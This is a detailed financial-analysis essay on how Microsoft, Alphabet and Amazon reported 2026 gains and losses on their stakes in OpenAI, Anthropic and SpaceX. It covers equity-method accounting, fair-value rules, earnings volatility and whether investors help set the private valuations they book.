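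For fiscal 2026, Microsoft reported a pre-tax gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI, after losses of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024, which leaves a net gain of about $0.2 billion over the three years. By June 2026 it recorded its equity-method holdings at $12.0 billion, close to the $11.9 billion in cash it had paid into OpenAI. Microsoft therefore records a stake worth about $213 billion at no more than $12.0 billion.

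In the latest quarter, to September 2026, OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

### The disputed June quarter

Press reports disagreed about how the OpenAI investment affected Microsoft's results in the quarter to June 2026. Bort (2026), in *Microsoft logs $3.2B from Anthropic investment, but OpenAI was a mixed bag*, reported that Microsoft had marked the investment down by $600 million. Webrazzi's *Microsoft, Anthropic yatırımından 3,2 milyar dolarlık kazanç elde etti* (2026) reported that it contributed $480 million to net income.

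Microsoft (2026) confirms Webrazzi's account, stating that gains from OpenAI increased its net income by $480 million, or $0.07 a share. The confusion probably comes from a table in the same release that shows the OpenAI adjustment in brackets, which indicate a negative number. The table removes OpenAI's effect from reported net income, so a gain appears as a subtraction.

The $600 million probably comes from Microsoft's pre-tax gain from OpenAI, which was $5.9 billion for the first nine months of fiscal 2026 and $6.5 billion for the full year. The difference of about $0.6 billion is a gain for the June quarter, not a loss.

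Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* gives a third figure, $3.4 billion in gains from OpenAI. But $3.4 billion was Microsoft's entire non-operating income for the quarter, and most of it came from Anthropic.

### Why Microsoft reports profit with and without OpenAI

Microsoft says it publishes adjusted figures to give investors more insight into its operations and make trends clearer. For example, Microsoft (2026) reported that net income in the quarter to December 2025 rose 60% from a year earlier, but only 23% excluding the impact of its OpenAI stake.

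A loss in the previous year can distort growth just as much. In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft's net income rose 32% as reported and 18% without OpenAI, although OpenAI added only $207 million. Most of the difference came from the $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI a year earlier, which lowered the base for comparison.

Microsoft has excluded OpenAI's effect from its adjusted net income both when it was a loss and when it was a gain, so the adjustment doesn't remove only bad news. But the adjustment covers only OpenAI, and Microsoft left a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in adjusted net income for the June 2026 quarter. At a 24% tax rate, that gain was worth about $2.4 billion after tax. Without it, adjusted net income would have grown by about 14% instead of the reported 22%. Microsoft did disclose the gain near the top of its results, among several unusual items that together added $0.27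 a share compared with its forecast.

### One investor, two labs

Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is far below the 20% at which significant influence is presumed. Microsoft seems to account for it as Amazon did for its preferred stock, by updating the recorded value when a new price appears. Its annual report does not specify the method used for Anthropic, but two facts are consistent with this one. The gain came in the quarter of Anthropic's May funding round, and the recorded value of Microsoft's private holdings under the measurement alternative rose from $2.9 billion to $12.4 billion over the fiscal year.

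The gain also gives a rough idea of the stake's size. In May, Anthropic's share price rose to about 2.37 times its February level. If Microsoft bought at the February price, a $3.2 billion gain implies that it had invested about $2.3 billion, for roughly 0.6% of the company. That would be a little under half of the $5 billion it had promised.

Microsoft's stake of about 0.6% in Anthropic added $3.2 billion to its pre-tax profit in one quarter, while its stake of about 25% in OpenAI added $0.6 billion. The difference comes from the accounting and is little evidence of which lab was doing better. A lab that grows quickly by spending heavily on compute can lose money while its share price rises sharply. Microsoft would report a gain on such a lab under the measurement alternative, but a loss under the equity method until the lab sold new shares.

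Suppose employees of OpenAI and Anthropic sell some of their own shares to outside investors at twice the last price. Microsoft would then have an observable price for Anthropic and would report a gain if the shares were similar enough to its own. It would report no gain on OpenAI, because the buyers' money goes to the employees and leaves OpenAI's net assets unchanged.

Microsoft reported almost nothing from its OpenAI stake for the March 2026 quarter and $0.6 billion before tax for the June quarter, even though OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March could have brought it another large dilution gain. An investor with a 25% stake and no special repayment rights would see its share of OpenAI's net assets rise by about $2.5 billion for every $10 billion of new cash. OpenAI's operating losses may have offset the dilution gains. The new investors may also have the right to be repaid first,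 in which case much of their money would go back to them in the hypothetical liquidation of OpenAI that Microsoft uses to calculate its share. Some of the cash, including the conditional part of Amazon's investment, had not yet arrived.

### The accounting test of significant influence

Microsoft's use of the equity method implies that it has "significant influence" over OpenAI, an accounting term for the ability to affect a company's operating and financial policies without controlling it. Under US rules, an investor with 20% or more of a company's voting stock is presumed to have this influence unless there is strong evidence against it. An investor with less than 20% is presumed not to have it unless it can be demonstrated. The Accounting Principles Board, which then wrote the rules, set the threshold in 1971 so that companies would treat similar stakes in a reasonably uniform way.

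The percentage is only a starting point. Other signs of influence are:

- a seat on the board
- a part in making the company's policies
- material transactions between the two companies
- exchanges of managers
- dependence on the investor's technology
- a large stake compared with those of the other shareholders

Some facts are evidence against influence even when the investor owns more than 20% of the company. The company may be fighting the investor in court, or a small group may own most of the shares and run the company without regard to the investor's views. The investor may have signed away important shareholder rights, or tried to get a board seat and failed.

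Microsoft's 25% is above the threshold, and its transactions with OpenAI are material. The equity method makes OpenAI a "related party", so Microsoft must disclose their dealings. It reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) put the figure for the following quarter at $10 billion.

The 20% presumption counts only votes, so Amazon's non-voting Class N shares, which are 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, count as zero. Converting its notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but the notes don't count toward the 20% either, because the test excludes votes an investor might obtain later and these notes convert into Class N shares anyway.

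An investor without votes can still have significant influence if the other signs are strong enough. Anthropic's large purchases from Amazon and its use of Amazon's chips are two of those signs. But the equity method applies only to ordinary shares and to investments that closely resemble them. Preferred stock with a meaningful right to be repaid first usually doesn't qualify, however much influence its owner has. Amazon's use of the measurement alternative therefore doesn't prove that its accountants looked at these facts and found no significant influence.

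This changed when Amazon's preferred stock became Class N stock at the listing. Class N has the same claim on dividends as the public shares, so the type of share probably no longer rules out the equity method. Amazon's treatment of the stake in its fourth-quarter accounts should therefore be better evidence of how it judges its own influence than its earlier accounts are.

### How much the method reveals about power

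Microsoft's use of the equity method is weak evidence that it has power over OpenAI's decisions. Anyone could have predicted the method from Microsoft's 25% stake, because accounting rules presume that an investor with 20% or more has significant influence. The accounting is further evidence only that Microsoft and its auditor, Deloitte, did not find enough reason to overturn that presumption.

Microsoft's use of the equity method before the restructuring is even weaker evidence of influence. Its investment was then in OpenAI Global, LLC, a limited liability company. US accounting rules treat many such companies like partnerships, in which investors generally use the equity method for stakes above 3% to 5%. Microsoft might have had to use it even with a much smaller stake and little influence.

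If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would have to consolidate it, adding all of OpenAI's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own accounts. It doesn't, so Microsoft and Deloitte have also concluded that it lacks control. But significant influence without control covers a wide range. An investor whose advice the managers usually take and an investor who can block a merger could both use the equity method.

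The test also depends on whether an investor is able to influence policy, not on whether it has done so or on which subjects. If a company consulted its largest investor about budgets and data centers but kept it out of decisions about safety testing, the investor's accounts would look the same as if it could delay a model's release. Microsoft booked $1.5 billion of losses on OpenAI in fiscal 2024, mostly under the equity method, although it had no vote on OpenAI's board at any time that year. Its shares still do not let it choose the directors, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints them.

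The test can miss power as well as overstate it. A cloud company that supplies most of a lab's compute could have a strong bargaining position without owning any shares, and its accounts would show no equity-method entry. Comparing Microsoft's accounting method with Amazon's therefore can't show which company has more influence over its lab.

The judgment about influence could, however, greatly affect Microsoft's profit. While Microsoft uses the equity method, OpenAI's planned listing would not require it to revalue its stake at the market price, though it could record another dilution gain if OpenAI issued new shares. If Microsoft lost significant influence after the listing, it would have to value its shares at the market price and report the increase over their recorded value as profit. Even a 20% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $170 billion at the March 2026 valuation, while Microsoft's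 stake had a recorded value of no more than $12 billion in June.

Microsoft's stake is not close to leaving the equity method. Unless Microsoft sold some of its shares, its stake would fall from 25% to 20% only if OpenAI increased its share count by about a quarter. Even below 20%, Microsoft's large transactions with OpenAI could still amount to significant influence and keep the stake under the equity method.

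## Whether the gains should count as profit

Alphabet earned about $40 billion of operating income in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but its net income was $62.6 billion, $112.2 billion and $26.5 billion. Most of the variation came from changes in the value of its shares in other companies, above all Anthropic and SpaceX. The table shows Alphabet's profit with and without those changes. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

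| Billions of dollars | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 39.7 | 40.8 | 40.6 |
| Gain or loss on shares, before tax | +36.9 | +99.0 | −8.7 |
| Gain or loss on shares, after tax | +28.7 | +77* | −6.7 |
| Net income as reported | 62.6 | 112.2 | 26.5 |
| Net income without the gain or loss | 33.9* | 35* | 33.2* |

Alphabet (2026) gives the after-tax effect for the first quarter, and *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) gives it for the third. The second-quarter figure is based on a tax rate of about 22% on the gain, as in the other two quarters. At that rate, the rest of Alphabet's second-quarter profit would have been taxed at only 12%, compared with 16% in the first quarter and 19% in the third. Profit without the gain may therefore have been closer to $33 billion than $35 billion.

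By either figure, Alphabet's profit excluding the gains hardly changed from quarter to quarter. The gains made up about half of its $201.2 billion net income over the nine months.

### The case for counting them

The Financial Accounting Standards Board's main reason for the 2018 rule was that shares have no repayment date. A bondholder can ignore the market price and wait for the borrower to pay, but a shareholder gets money only from dividends or a sale. The Board therefore considered the current price the most useful measure of the shares' value and required companies to include changes in that price in net income.

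Supporters of the rule also point out that the wealth is real and belongs to the investor's shareholders. Alphabet paid less than $1 billion for its SpaceX stake in 2015, and by June 2026 the stake was worth at least $94.1 billion. A measure of profit that left out this gain would miss one of Alphabet's best investments.

The old rule also let managers choose when to report a gain. Suppose a company owns two listed stakes that cost $10 million each. One is now worth $30 million and the other $4 million, so the company is $14 million better off. Under the old rule, a manager who wanted to raise the quarter's profit could sell the first stake and report a $20 million gain, while the loss on the second stayed out of net income unless the company judged it to be lasting. Under the 2018 rule, the company reports a $14 million gain whether or not it sells either stake.

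Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire Hathaway, wrote in his shareholder letter for 2010 that he could quite legally make the company's net income "almost any number we would like" by choosing which shares to sell. He said he didn't do this. But Barth, Gómez-Biscarri, Kasznik and López-Espinosa (2017), in *Bank Earnings and Regulatory Capital Management Using Available for Sale Securities*, found that US banks timed their sales of securities to smooth their earnings.

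This kind of timing can mislead professionals too. In *Comprehensive Income Reporting and Analysts' Valuation Judgments* (1998), Hirst and Hopkins asked 96 analysts and portfolio managers to value a company. The participants valued it more highly when its managers had raised earnings by selling securities that had gone up, unless the accounts clearly displayed the unrealized gains.

Under the old rule, once Alphabet was free to sell its SpaceX shares, it could have sold a tenth of them in a quarter of its choice and reported a profit of about $9 billion. Now a sale adds to profit only the change in the shares' price since the last quarter-end.

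The last argument is that readers who dislike the gains can subtract them. In its first-quarter release, Alphabet states how much the gain added to tax, net income and earnings per share, and warns that such gains could make future results volatile. For the second quarter, Alphabet (2026) lists $98.0 billion of other income among its headline points, but the next point is a 294% rise in earnings per share, with no adjusted figure. Readers have to subtract the gain themselves, whereas Microsoft publishes its net income excluding the effect of OpenAI.

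### Volatility

Buffett became the best-known critic of the 2018 rule. In his letter for 2017, he warned that it would cause "wild and capricious swings" in Berkshire's net income and make that figure "useless" for analysis. Berkshire owned about $170 billion of listed shares, which could easily change in value by $10 billion in a quarter. He worried that news reports would focus on net income and frighten or encourage investors for no good reason.

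Berkshire's results swung immediately. It lost $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2018, made $12.0 billion in the second and $18.5 billion in the third, and lost $25.4 billion in the fourth. Its net income for the year was $4.0 billion, although Buffett put its operating earnings at $24.8 billion.

Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, thinks the AI stakes have proved the rule's critics right. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*, that when the rule came in, "everyone said it would make earnings unnecessarily volatile". He said the first-quarter results suggested that the rule "wasn't the best idea" the Board had ever had. He calls the accounting itself uncontroversial, but raises a separate concern that investors can influence the prices they book.

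Alphabet's third quarter illustrates Buffett's point. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported a 24% drop in net income. But the year-earlier quarter included a $10.7 billion gain on shares, and the latest included the $8.7 billion loss. Excluding both, and assuming the earlier gain was taxed at 22%, Alphabet's profit rose by about 25%.

The usual reply is that the investments themselves are volatile and that accounts should not hide it. An investor with $94 billion in SpaceX does have volatile wealth. This reply works well for SpaceX, which now has a daily price, but less well for Anthropic before its listing, when gains appeared only after funding rounds, even if the lab was growing steadily.

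Buffett's alternative of going back to the old rule would make profit smoother but no better as a guide to how the investments had done. In the same 2017 letter, he said he had long told shareholders to ignore Berkshire's realized gains because they fluctuated as randomly as the unrealized ones. Berkshire had sometimes reported large gains from sales in periods when its portfolio did badly.

As a compromise, international accounting rules let a company that buys shares it doesn't intend to trade choose to record all later price changes in other comprehensive income. The choice is permanent, and the gain never enters profit, even after a sale. This keeps price swings out of profit and prevents the company from timing sales to increase it. But if Alphabet used this method and sold its SpaceX shares for $94 billion in cash, none of its gain would count as profit.

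### Separating Anthropic from SpaceX

Critics also object that these gains depend on events outside the investor's business. Alphabet's managers don't run SpaceX, and shareholders can learn little about Google's advertising sales from SpaceX's share price. Supporters of counting the gains reply that the managers chose to buy and keep the stake, so shareholders should be able to judge the result. But Alphabet doesn't disclose which stake produced which gain, and shareholders would need that information to judge.

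Alphabet's second-quarter filing names SpaceX but describes its main private holding, presumably Anthropic, only as "a private company". It doesn't give separate gains for the two. According to Ehsan, Alphabet has also not disclosed how many SpaceX shares it owns or what percentage of the company they represent.

The third-quarter loss is the easiest to explain. Alphabet held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock at the June closing price of $170.86, or about 551 million shares. By the end of September, the price had fallen $20 to $150.86, for a loss of about $11.0 billion. Alphabet's net loss on shares was about $2.4 billion smaller, so its other holdings must have gained that much. Anthropic held no funding round that quarter, so it probably had no effect.

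The balance sheet is consistent with this estimate. Alphabet held $101.2 billion of listed shares in June, and subtracting the SpaceX loss leaves $90.2 billion, close to the $90.4 billion that AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026) gives for September.

The second quarter is harder, because SpaceX went public partway through it. The filing divides the $99.0 billion as follows:

- $77.4 billion on shares in private companies, which can include both Anthropic and SpaceX before its listing
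- $21.4 billion on listed and other shares, nearly all of it probably SpaceX after its listing
- $0.3 billion on shares that Alphabet sold

Alphabet also says it revalued $87.9 billion of the private shares it still held in June. If nearly all of these were Anthropic shares and they rose to 2.37 times their earlier value, as Amazon's did, they would have started at about $37 billion and gained about $51 billion. The other $48 billion of Alphabet's gain would then be mostly from SpaceX. This is a roughly even split, whereas Fortune (2026) attributes most of the gain to SpaceX. Fortune could be right if the $87.9 billion includes a lot of stock in other private companies, because Anthropic's part would then be smaller.

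Roytburg attributes the first-quarter gain primarily to Anthropic, but Alphabet's filing for the quarter casts doubt on this. It shows that Alphabet revalued $73.6 billion of private shares. By the estimate above, its Anthropic shares were worth at most about $37 billion at the time, so Alphabet must have revalued other shares worth about as much. The obvious candidate is SpaceX, whose takeover of xAI in February probably set a new price for its shares.

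If Alphabet's Anthropic shares rose by 83% that quarter, as Amazon's existing preferred stock did, they gained at most about $17 billion, less than half of the $36.9 billion total. A large part of the profit that readers attributed to Anthropic may therefore have come from Alphabet's stake in SpaceX.

### Gains without cash

Alphabet's record second quarter brought in far less cash than its profit suggests. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet reported $174.8 billion of net income, but its cash flow statement subtracts $135.8 billion of that as gains on securities. In the second quarter, it reported a profit of $112.2 billion and also raised $49.6 billion by selling new shares. Its long-term debt doubled in six months, to $98.2 billion.

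Alphabet couldn't have raised that money by selling SpaceX stock. At the end of June, $80.0 billion of its stake was under short-term sale restrictions, and another $14.1 billion was restricted through the third quarter of 2027.

Defenders of the rule answer that profit has never meant cash. A company that delivers goods in March and is paid in May reports the sale in March. But that company's customer owes a fixed amount by a known date, while nobody owes Alphabet the June price of its SpaceX shares. Alphabet gained roughly $21 billion on those shares between the listing and the end of June, then lost about half of that gain in the next three months.

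### Gains that may not recur

A company that sells $25 billion of cloud computing in one quarter will probably sell a similar amount in the next. A gain on shares doesn't predict another gain, because the share price would have to rise again.

Alphabet's gains have at least been frequent. It gained $9.8 billion on shares in the first quarter of 2025, $1.3 billion in the second and $10.7 billion in the third, before the much larger gains of 2026. The fourth quarter of 2026 will probably bring another gain. Judging by the value of its stake and its purchase in November, Alphabet held about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares before the listing that month. If it recorded them at the May price of about $56, the listing price of $83 would add about $45 billion before tax.

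Regular gains are still hard to forecast when one is $1.3 billion and another is $99.0 billion. It would be wrong to exclude them all as "one-off" items for a company that keeps making large investments, but it would also be wrong to estimate a year's profit by multiplying the latest quarterly gain by four.

### Earnings per share and the price-earnings ratio

Investors often judge a share by its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. Unusual gains raise earnings and so make a share look cheap.

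Alphabet earned $16.36 a share in the first nine months of 2026, or $21.81 at an annual rate. Its share price just before the third-quarter results was $324.89, about 15 times the annual figure. Without the gains and losses on shares it held in other companies, Alphabet earned about $8.20 a share in the nine months, or $11 at an annual rate, and the share price was about 30 times that. An investor who looked only at reported earnings would think Alphabet was about half as expensive as it was relative to the profits of its own businesses.

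Removing the gains from earnings alone introduces a smaller error, because the share price still includes the value of the stakes. A consistent calculation also subtracts that value from the share price. Alphabet's listed and private investments come to about $18 per Alphabet share, and subtracting that lowers the price-to-earnings ratio from about 30 to about 28.

The accounts contain what an investor needs for this calculation, which supports the argument that disclosure is enough. But the distortion causes harm through stock-screening tools and news headlines, which often use the reported number.

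### How investors treat the gains

A one-time gain of $1 a share after tax adds about $1 to the value of each share in a company. An extra $1 of profit every year adds much more, perhaps $25 a share if the company trades at 25 times earnings. If investors understand the difference, a company's gains on shares it owns should move its own share price much less than an equal rise in operating profit.

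Academic research suggests that investors take unrealized gains into account. In *Is Comprehensive Income Superior to Net Income as a Measure of Firm Performance?*, Dhaliwal, Subramanyam and Trezevant (1999) tested several additions to US companies' net income. Only adding unrealized gains and losses on securities made income track the companies' stock returns more closely, and the effect came mainly from financial companies.

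Jones and Smith (2011) compared items in other comprehensive income with special items in net income, such as restructuring charges, from 1986 to 2005. Investors priced both, but special items had no lasting effect on later earnings, while gains and losses in other comprehensive income partly reversed.

Investors also seem to care how a company arrived at a value. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) studied US banks' reports from 2008 and found that investors put less weight on Level 3 assets, whose values are the least observable, than on assets in Levels 1 and 2. But companies don't always classify private investments consistently. Alphabet puts most of its revalued private shares in Level 2, which is for values based on observable prices, while Amazon puts its Anthropic investment in Level 3.

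These studies predate the 2018 rule and mostly concern ordinary securities, so they can't show how investors price a $99 billion gain at a technology company. The reactions to the 2026 results are more direct evidence, though each set of results contained plenty of other news.

Analysts mostly left the gains out of their forecasts. They expected Alphabet to earn $2.88 a share in the second quarter, according to Fortune, but it reported $9.11. Without the gain, it earned about $2.70 to $2.85, slightly less than forecast.

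After the results, though, the gains can enter the average forecasts that investors consult. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, called operating income a "cleaner measure" of Amazon's second quarter than earnings per share. They also reported that analysts had raised their forecasts of Amazon's 2026 earnings per share by 42.2%, to $12.97, but their operating income forecasts by only 5%. They read the revisions as a sign of confidence in Amazon's cloud business. But the earnings forecast rose by about $3.85 a share, and most of that reflects Amazon's second-quarter non-operating income, which was worth about $3.70 a share after tax.

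Share prices suggest that investors paid more attention to the companies' businesses than to the gains on their stakes. After Alphabet's first-quarter results, its shares rose $22.48 to $369.79 in after-hours trading, according to RTTNews' *Alphabet Q1 Profit Nearly Doubles* (2026). Alphabet's gain on its shareholdings was worth only $2.35 per Alphabet share, and part of it was predictable because Anthropic had announced its new valuation in February. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 63%.

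The third quarter is a better test because anyone could follow the SpaceX share price every day and anticipate the loss. Alphabet reported its results four weeks after the quarter ended. Its shares fell about 10% after hours, from $324.89 to $292.50. The drop was about $32 a share, while the loss on its investments was $0.55 a share.

Most of the fall must therefore have had other causes. ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported revenue of $127.58 billion, slightly below the $127.97 billion analysts expected, and an earnings forecast of about $3.01 a share. Without the investment loss, Alphabet earned $2.67 a share, $0.34 short of that forecast. The company also spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other equipment in the quarter, $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in.

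## Whether investors help to set the price they book

SpaceX's share price comes from a public market, so nobody suspects Alphabet of setting it. Before November 2026, Anthropic negotiated its share price with a few dozen investors in each funding round. Some already owned shares and would report a gain if the price rose.

Critics see a feedback loop when a cloud company owns part of a lab. The company puts in more money or promises the lab compute, the lab's share price rises, and the company books a gain on the shares it already held. Roytburg says that the more Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, the more profit they can report. Willens, the accounting consultant, said the two companies can "control or influence the value of one of their own assets".

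Accounting rules don't prevent an investor from helping to set the price at which it books its stake. In May 2026, Amazon revalued its older stock at the price of a funding round in which it was also a buyer.

### How much depends on the investor's own money

Suppose a company owns 10% of a lab last valued at $380 billion, so its stake is worth $38 billion. The lab then raises $65 billion, including $5 billion from the company, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Subtracting the new cash leaves the older shares worth $900 billion, so the company's original stake is worth $90 billion. The company books a gain of $52 billion, more than ten times what it invested in the round.

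How much of that gain the $5 billion caused depends on what the other investors would have paid without it.

| Price others would have paid | Value of all older shares | Company's old stake | Gain that depends on its $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same price | $900 billion | $90 billion | None |
| 10% less | $810 billion | $81 billion | $9 billion |
| Half as much | $450 billion | $45 billion | $45 billion |
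| Only the previous price | $380 billion | $38 billion | $52 billion |

If another investor would have taken the company's place on the same terms, the company's $5 billion did not affect the price. The whole gain depends on that $5 billion only if nobody else would have paid more than the previous price, which is hard to believe when others are investing $60 billion.

The second row shows why the charge is still worth taking seriously. If others would have paid 10% less, the company has overpaid by $0.5 billion on its $5 billion purchase but can report $9 billion more profit. An investor with a large old stake and a small new purchase therefore has little reason to argue for a lower price. However, the $0.5 billion loss is permanent, while the extra profit would reverse as soon as someone else set a lower price.

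Roytburg's rule is too simple because buying more shares at an unchanged price produces no gain. In April 2026, Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock at the February price. It gained on those shares only about five weeks later, when the May round raised the price.

Promises of compute are harder to judge. When Anthropic (2026) announced the May round, it also described recent agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. A lab short of chips has to turn customers away, so investors presumably paid more because of these agreements. Part of Amazon's gain therefore probably came from its own promise. But if the compute lets Anthropic serve more paying customers, the lab is worth more. The objection applies only where a promise raises the price by more than the lab's improved prospects justify.

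### Who agreed the prices

The usual defense of the prices investors book is that outsiders set them. In a funding round, one or more lead investors normally negotiate the terms that the others accept. The table combines the lead investors named by AllMind with the participants listed in *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares. It also includes OpenAI's rounds.

| Round | Money raised | Lead investors | Cloud and AI chip companies taking part |
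|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | None listed |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | None listed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Coatue | Microsoft and Nvidia, with part of the $15 billion they had promised |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Cloud companies, with $15 billion promised earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon |
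| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital | Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | SoftBank | Microsoft |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | Largest investors: Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Amazon with $50 billion, partly conditional, and Nvidia with $30 billion |

The defense is strong in Anthropic's case. Amazon put no cash into the September 2025 or February 2026 rounds, but booked gains of $9.5 billion after the first and $16.8 billion in the quarter of the second. It bought stock for cash later, in April and May. Roytburg made the charge about the first quarter of 2026, when Amazon bought no Anthropic shares for cash.

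The May round gives the critics a stronger case. The cloud companies supplied $15 billion, or 23% of the money, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which also profit from AI spending, added undisclosed amounts. But Amazon's $5 billion was less than 8% of the round. The cloud companies had also promised their money before the round, so Anthropic didn't need to offer them a particular price to get it. Their promises may still have supported a higher price by reducing the amount Anthropic needed from other investors.

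The evidence for supplier influence is better in the February round. According to Caproasia, Microsoft and Nvidia made their November 2025 commitments at a valuation of $350 billion. In February, GIC and Coatue led a round at $380 billion, including $30 billion of new money, so the older shares were again valued at $350 billion. The two suppliers may therefore have set the price that financial investors accepted three months later.

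However, Microsoft and Nvidia had no large earlier stake in Anthropic to revalue, and their competitors Amazon and Google made the biggest gains. The financial investors also got more for the same price, because Anthropic's run-rate revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion.

The lead investors also had some interest in a higher valuation. Anthropic named ten lead and co-lead investors in the May round, and all but Capital Group appear on Forge's list for February. Investment funds report the value of their holdings to their clients, and a higher valuation makes it easier to raise the next fund. An outside lead can therefore have the same temptation as Amazon, although a lead that supplies more of the new money also loses more by overpaying.

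Resale prices provide a separate check, because people who buy shares from employees and early investors usually have no cloud service to sell. Nasdaq Private Market lists a price of $283.12 for an Anthropic share in February 2026, 9% above the $259.14 that Forge gives for that month's round. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* reports that resale trades at the end of April implied a valuation of about $1 trillion, slightly more than investors agreed in May. These markets are small and have few sellers, so a handful of eager buyers can push up the price. Still, resale prices give no sign that the rounds were overpriced.

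In OpenAI's March 2026 round, by contrast, Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion, about two thirds. Both companies sell compute to OpenAI, so outsiders have much less reason to treat the $852 billion valuation as an independent price.

But the feedback loop also requires the investor to hold an older stake that it revalues. Amazon had no older stake in OpenAI, Nvidia's was small, and Microsoft's accounting method does not use the share price. SoftBank fits the charge best. It led the March 2025 round, promised another $30 billion in 2026, and reports changes in the value of its OpenAI stake as profit.

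### Why a fairly negotiated price can still mislead

A post-money valuation can be too high even if every investor is independent. The new shares usually carry protections that older shares lack, but the valuation treats all shares as equally valuable.

Suppose a lab has 90 ordinary shares and sells 10 preferred shares for $1 billion each, for a post-money valuation of $100 billion. Another company later buys the lab for $60 billion. The preferred shareholders can take either 10% of that, which is $6 billion, or the $10 billion they invested, so they take the $10 billion. The ordinary shareholders split the remaining $50 billion, or about $0.56 billion per share. An investor who foresaw this possibility would pay more for a preferred share than for an ordinary one, so the lab was worth less than $100 billion from the start.

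Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 US unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and used the companies' legal filings to find the rights attached to each class of shares. They used an option-pricing model to calculate what each class would receive across the range of values a company might have when it is sold or listed. From this they worked out how much the whole company had to be worth for the newest shares to be worth their price.

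Reported valuations were on average 48% above the study's estimates, and for 14 companies they were more than double. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average. The study estimated that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and so weren't unicorns.

Strong protections caused much of the difference. About 30% of the companies had promised to repay their newest investors before everyone else, 24% let them block a listing at a low price, and 15% guaranteed them a return if the company listed. The payments company Square gave such a guarantee in 2014, when investors paid $15.46 a share. It listed a year later at $9 and had to give those investors extra shares. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that Square was worth $2.2 billion at the time of the 2014 round, when its reported valuation was $6 billion.

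The 48% average probably overstates the problem for Anthropic. Forge describes fairly mild terms, under which all series of preferred stock ranked equally and holders could get back what they had paid, but no more unless they converted to ordinary shares. The right to get their money back matters mainly if another company buys the lab. In a listing, preferred stock normally turns into ordinary shares and loses that protection. Very few companies could afford a lab worth nearly $1 trillion, and competition authorities would probably object to those that could, so investors in the May round had good reason to expect a listing. In its summary, Forge doesn't say whether any investor had a guaranteed return. Such a guarantee would make the May price less reliable.

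OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is more doubtful on these grounds. Microsoft's rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage, so OpenAI's investors don't all have equal claims. Part of Amazon's investment depends on future events. Multiplying one share price by the total number of shares leaves out both complications.

### The listing as a test

Anthropic sold ordinary shares to the public in November 2026. Comparing their price with earlier rounds requires adjusting for a split, in which Anthropic evidently replaced each share with ten. Forge gives a price of $589.01 for the May round, which implies about 1.6 billion shares, counting those promised but not yet issued. The same kind of count gives about 18 billion at the listing, of which little more than 1 billion were newly sold. Adjusted for the split, the May price is $58.90.

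*Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) gives the first day's closing price, and *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives the opening price and the next day's close.

| Date | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Compared with May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 round | $5.61 | −90% |
| September 2025 round | $14.10 | −76% |
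| February 2026 round | $25.91 | −56% |
| May 2026 round | $58.90 | |
| Listing price | $83.00 | +41% |
| First trades, November 19 | $111.50 | +89% |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | +65% |
| Close, November 20 | $88.91 | +51% |

The public paid 41% more per share than investors in the May round, although the public's shares carried no right to be repaid first. The shares fell 8.5% on the second day of trading, in a week when the Nasdaq index fell 10%, but closed 51% above the May price.

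Amazon seems to have valued its older stock slightly below the May price of $58.90. The value it recorded after the round works out at about $56 a share, 5% less. The gap may reflect weaker rights attached to the older shares, or errors in estimating how many shares Amazon held. Either way, Amazon's second-quarter gain looks conservative compared with the price the public paid less than six months later.

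This doesn't prove that $58.90 was the right price in May, because Anthropic kept growing before it listed. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is $67 billion annualized, 43% above the run-rate revenue it reported in May, though the two figures aren't calculated in quite the same way. The share price rose by about the same percentage, so public investors paid roughly as much for each dollar of sales as private investors had. If Anthropic's ordinary shares had been overvalued by 56% in May, like those in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample, they would have been worth about $38 then and would have more than doubled by the listing, far outpacing sales. The comparison with sales makes a large overstatement in May unlikely, unless public investors overpaid too.

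Suppliers also took part in the listing, through the $26.0 billion private sale. Anthropic lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC as buyers. The sale brought in 22% of the $119.5 billion total, almost the same as the cloud companies' share of the May round.

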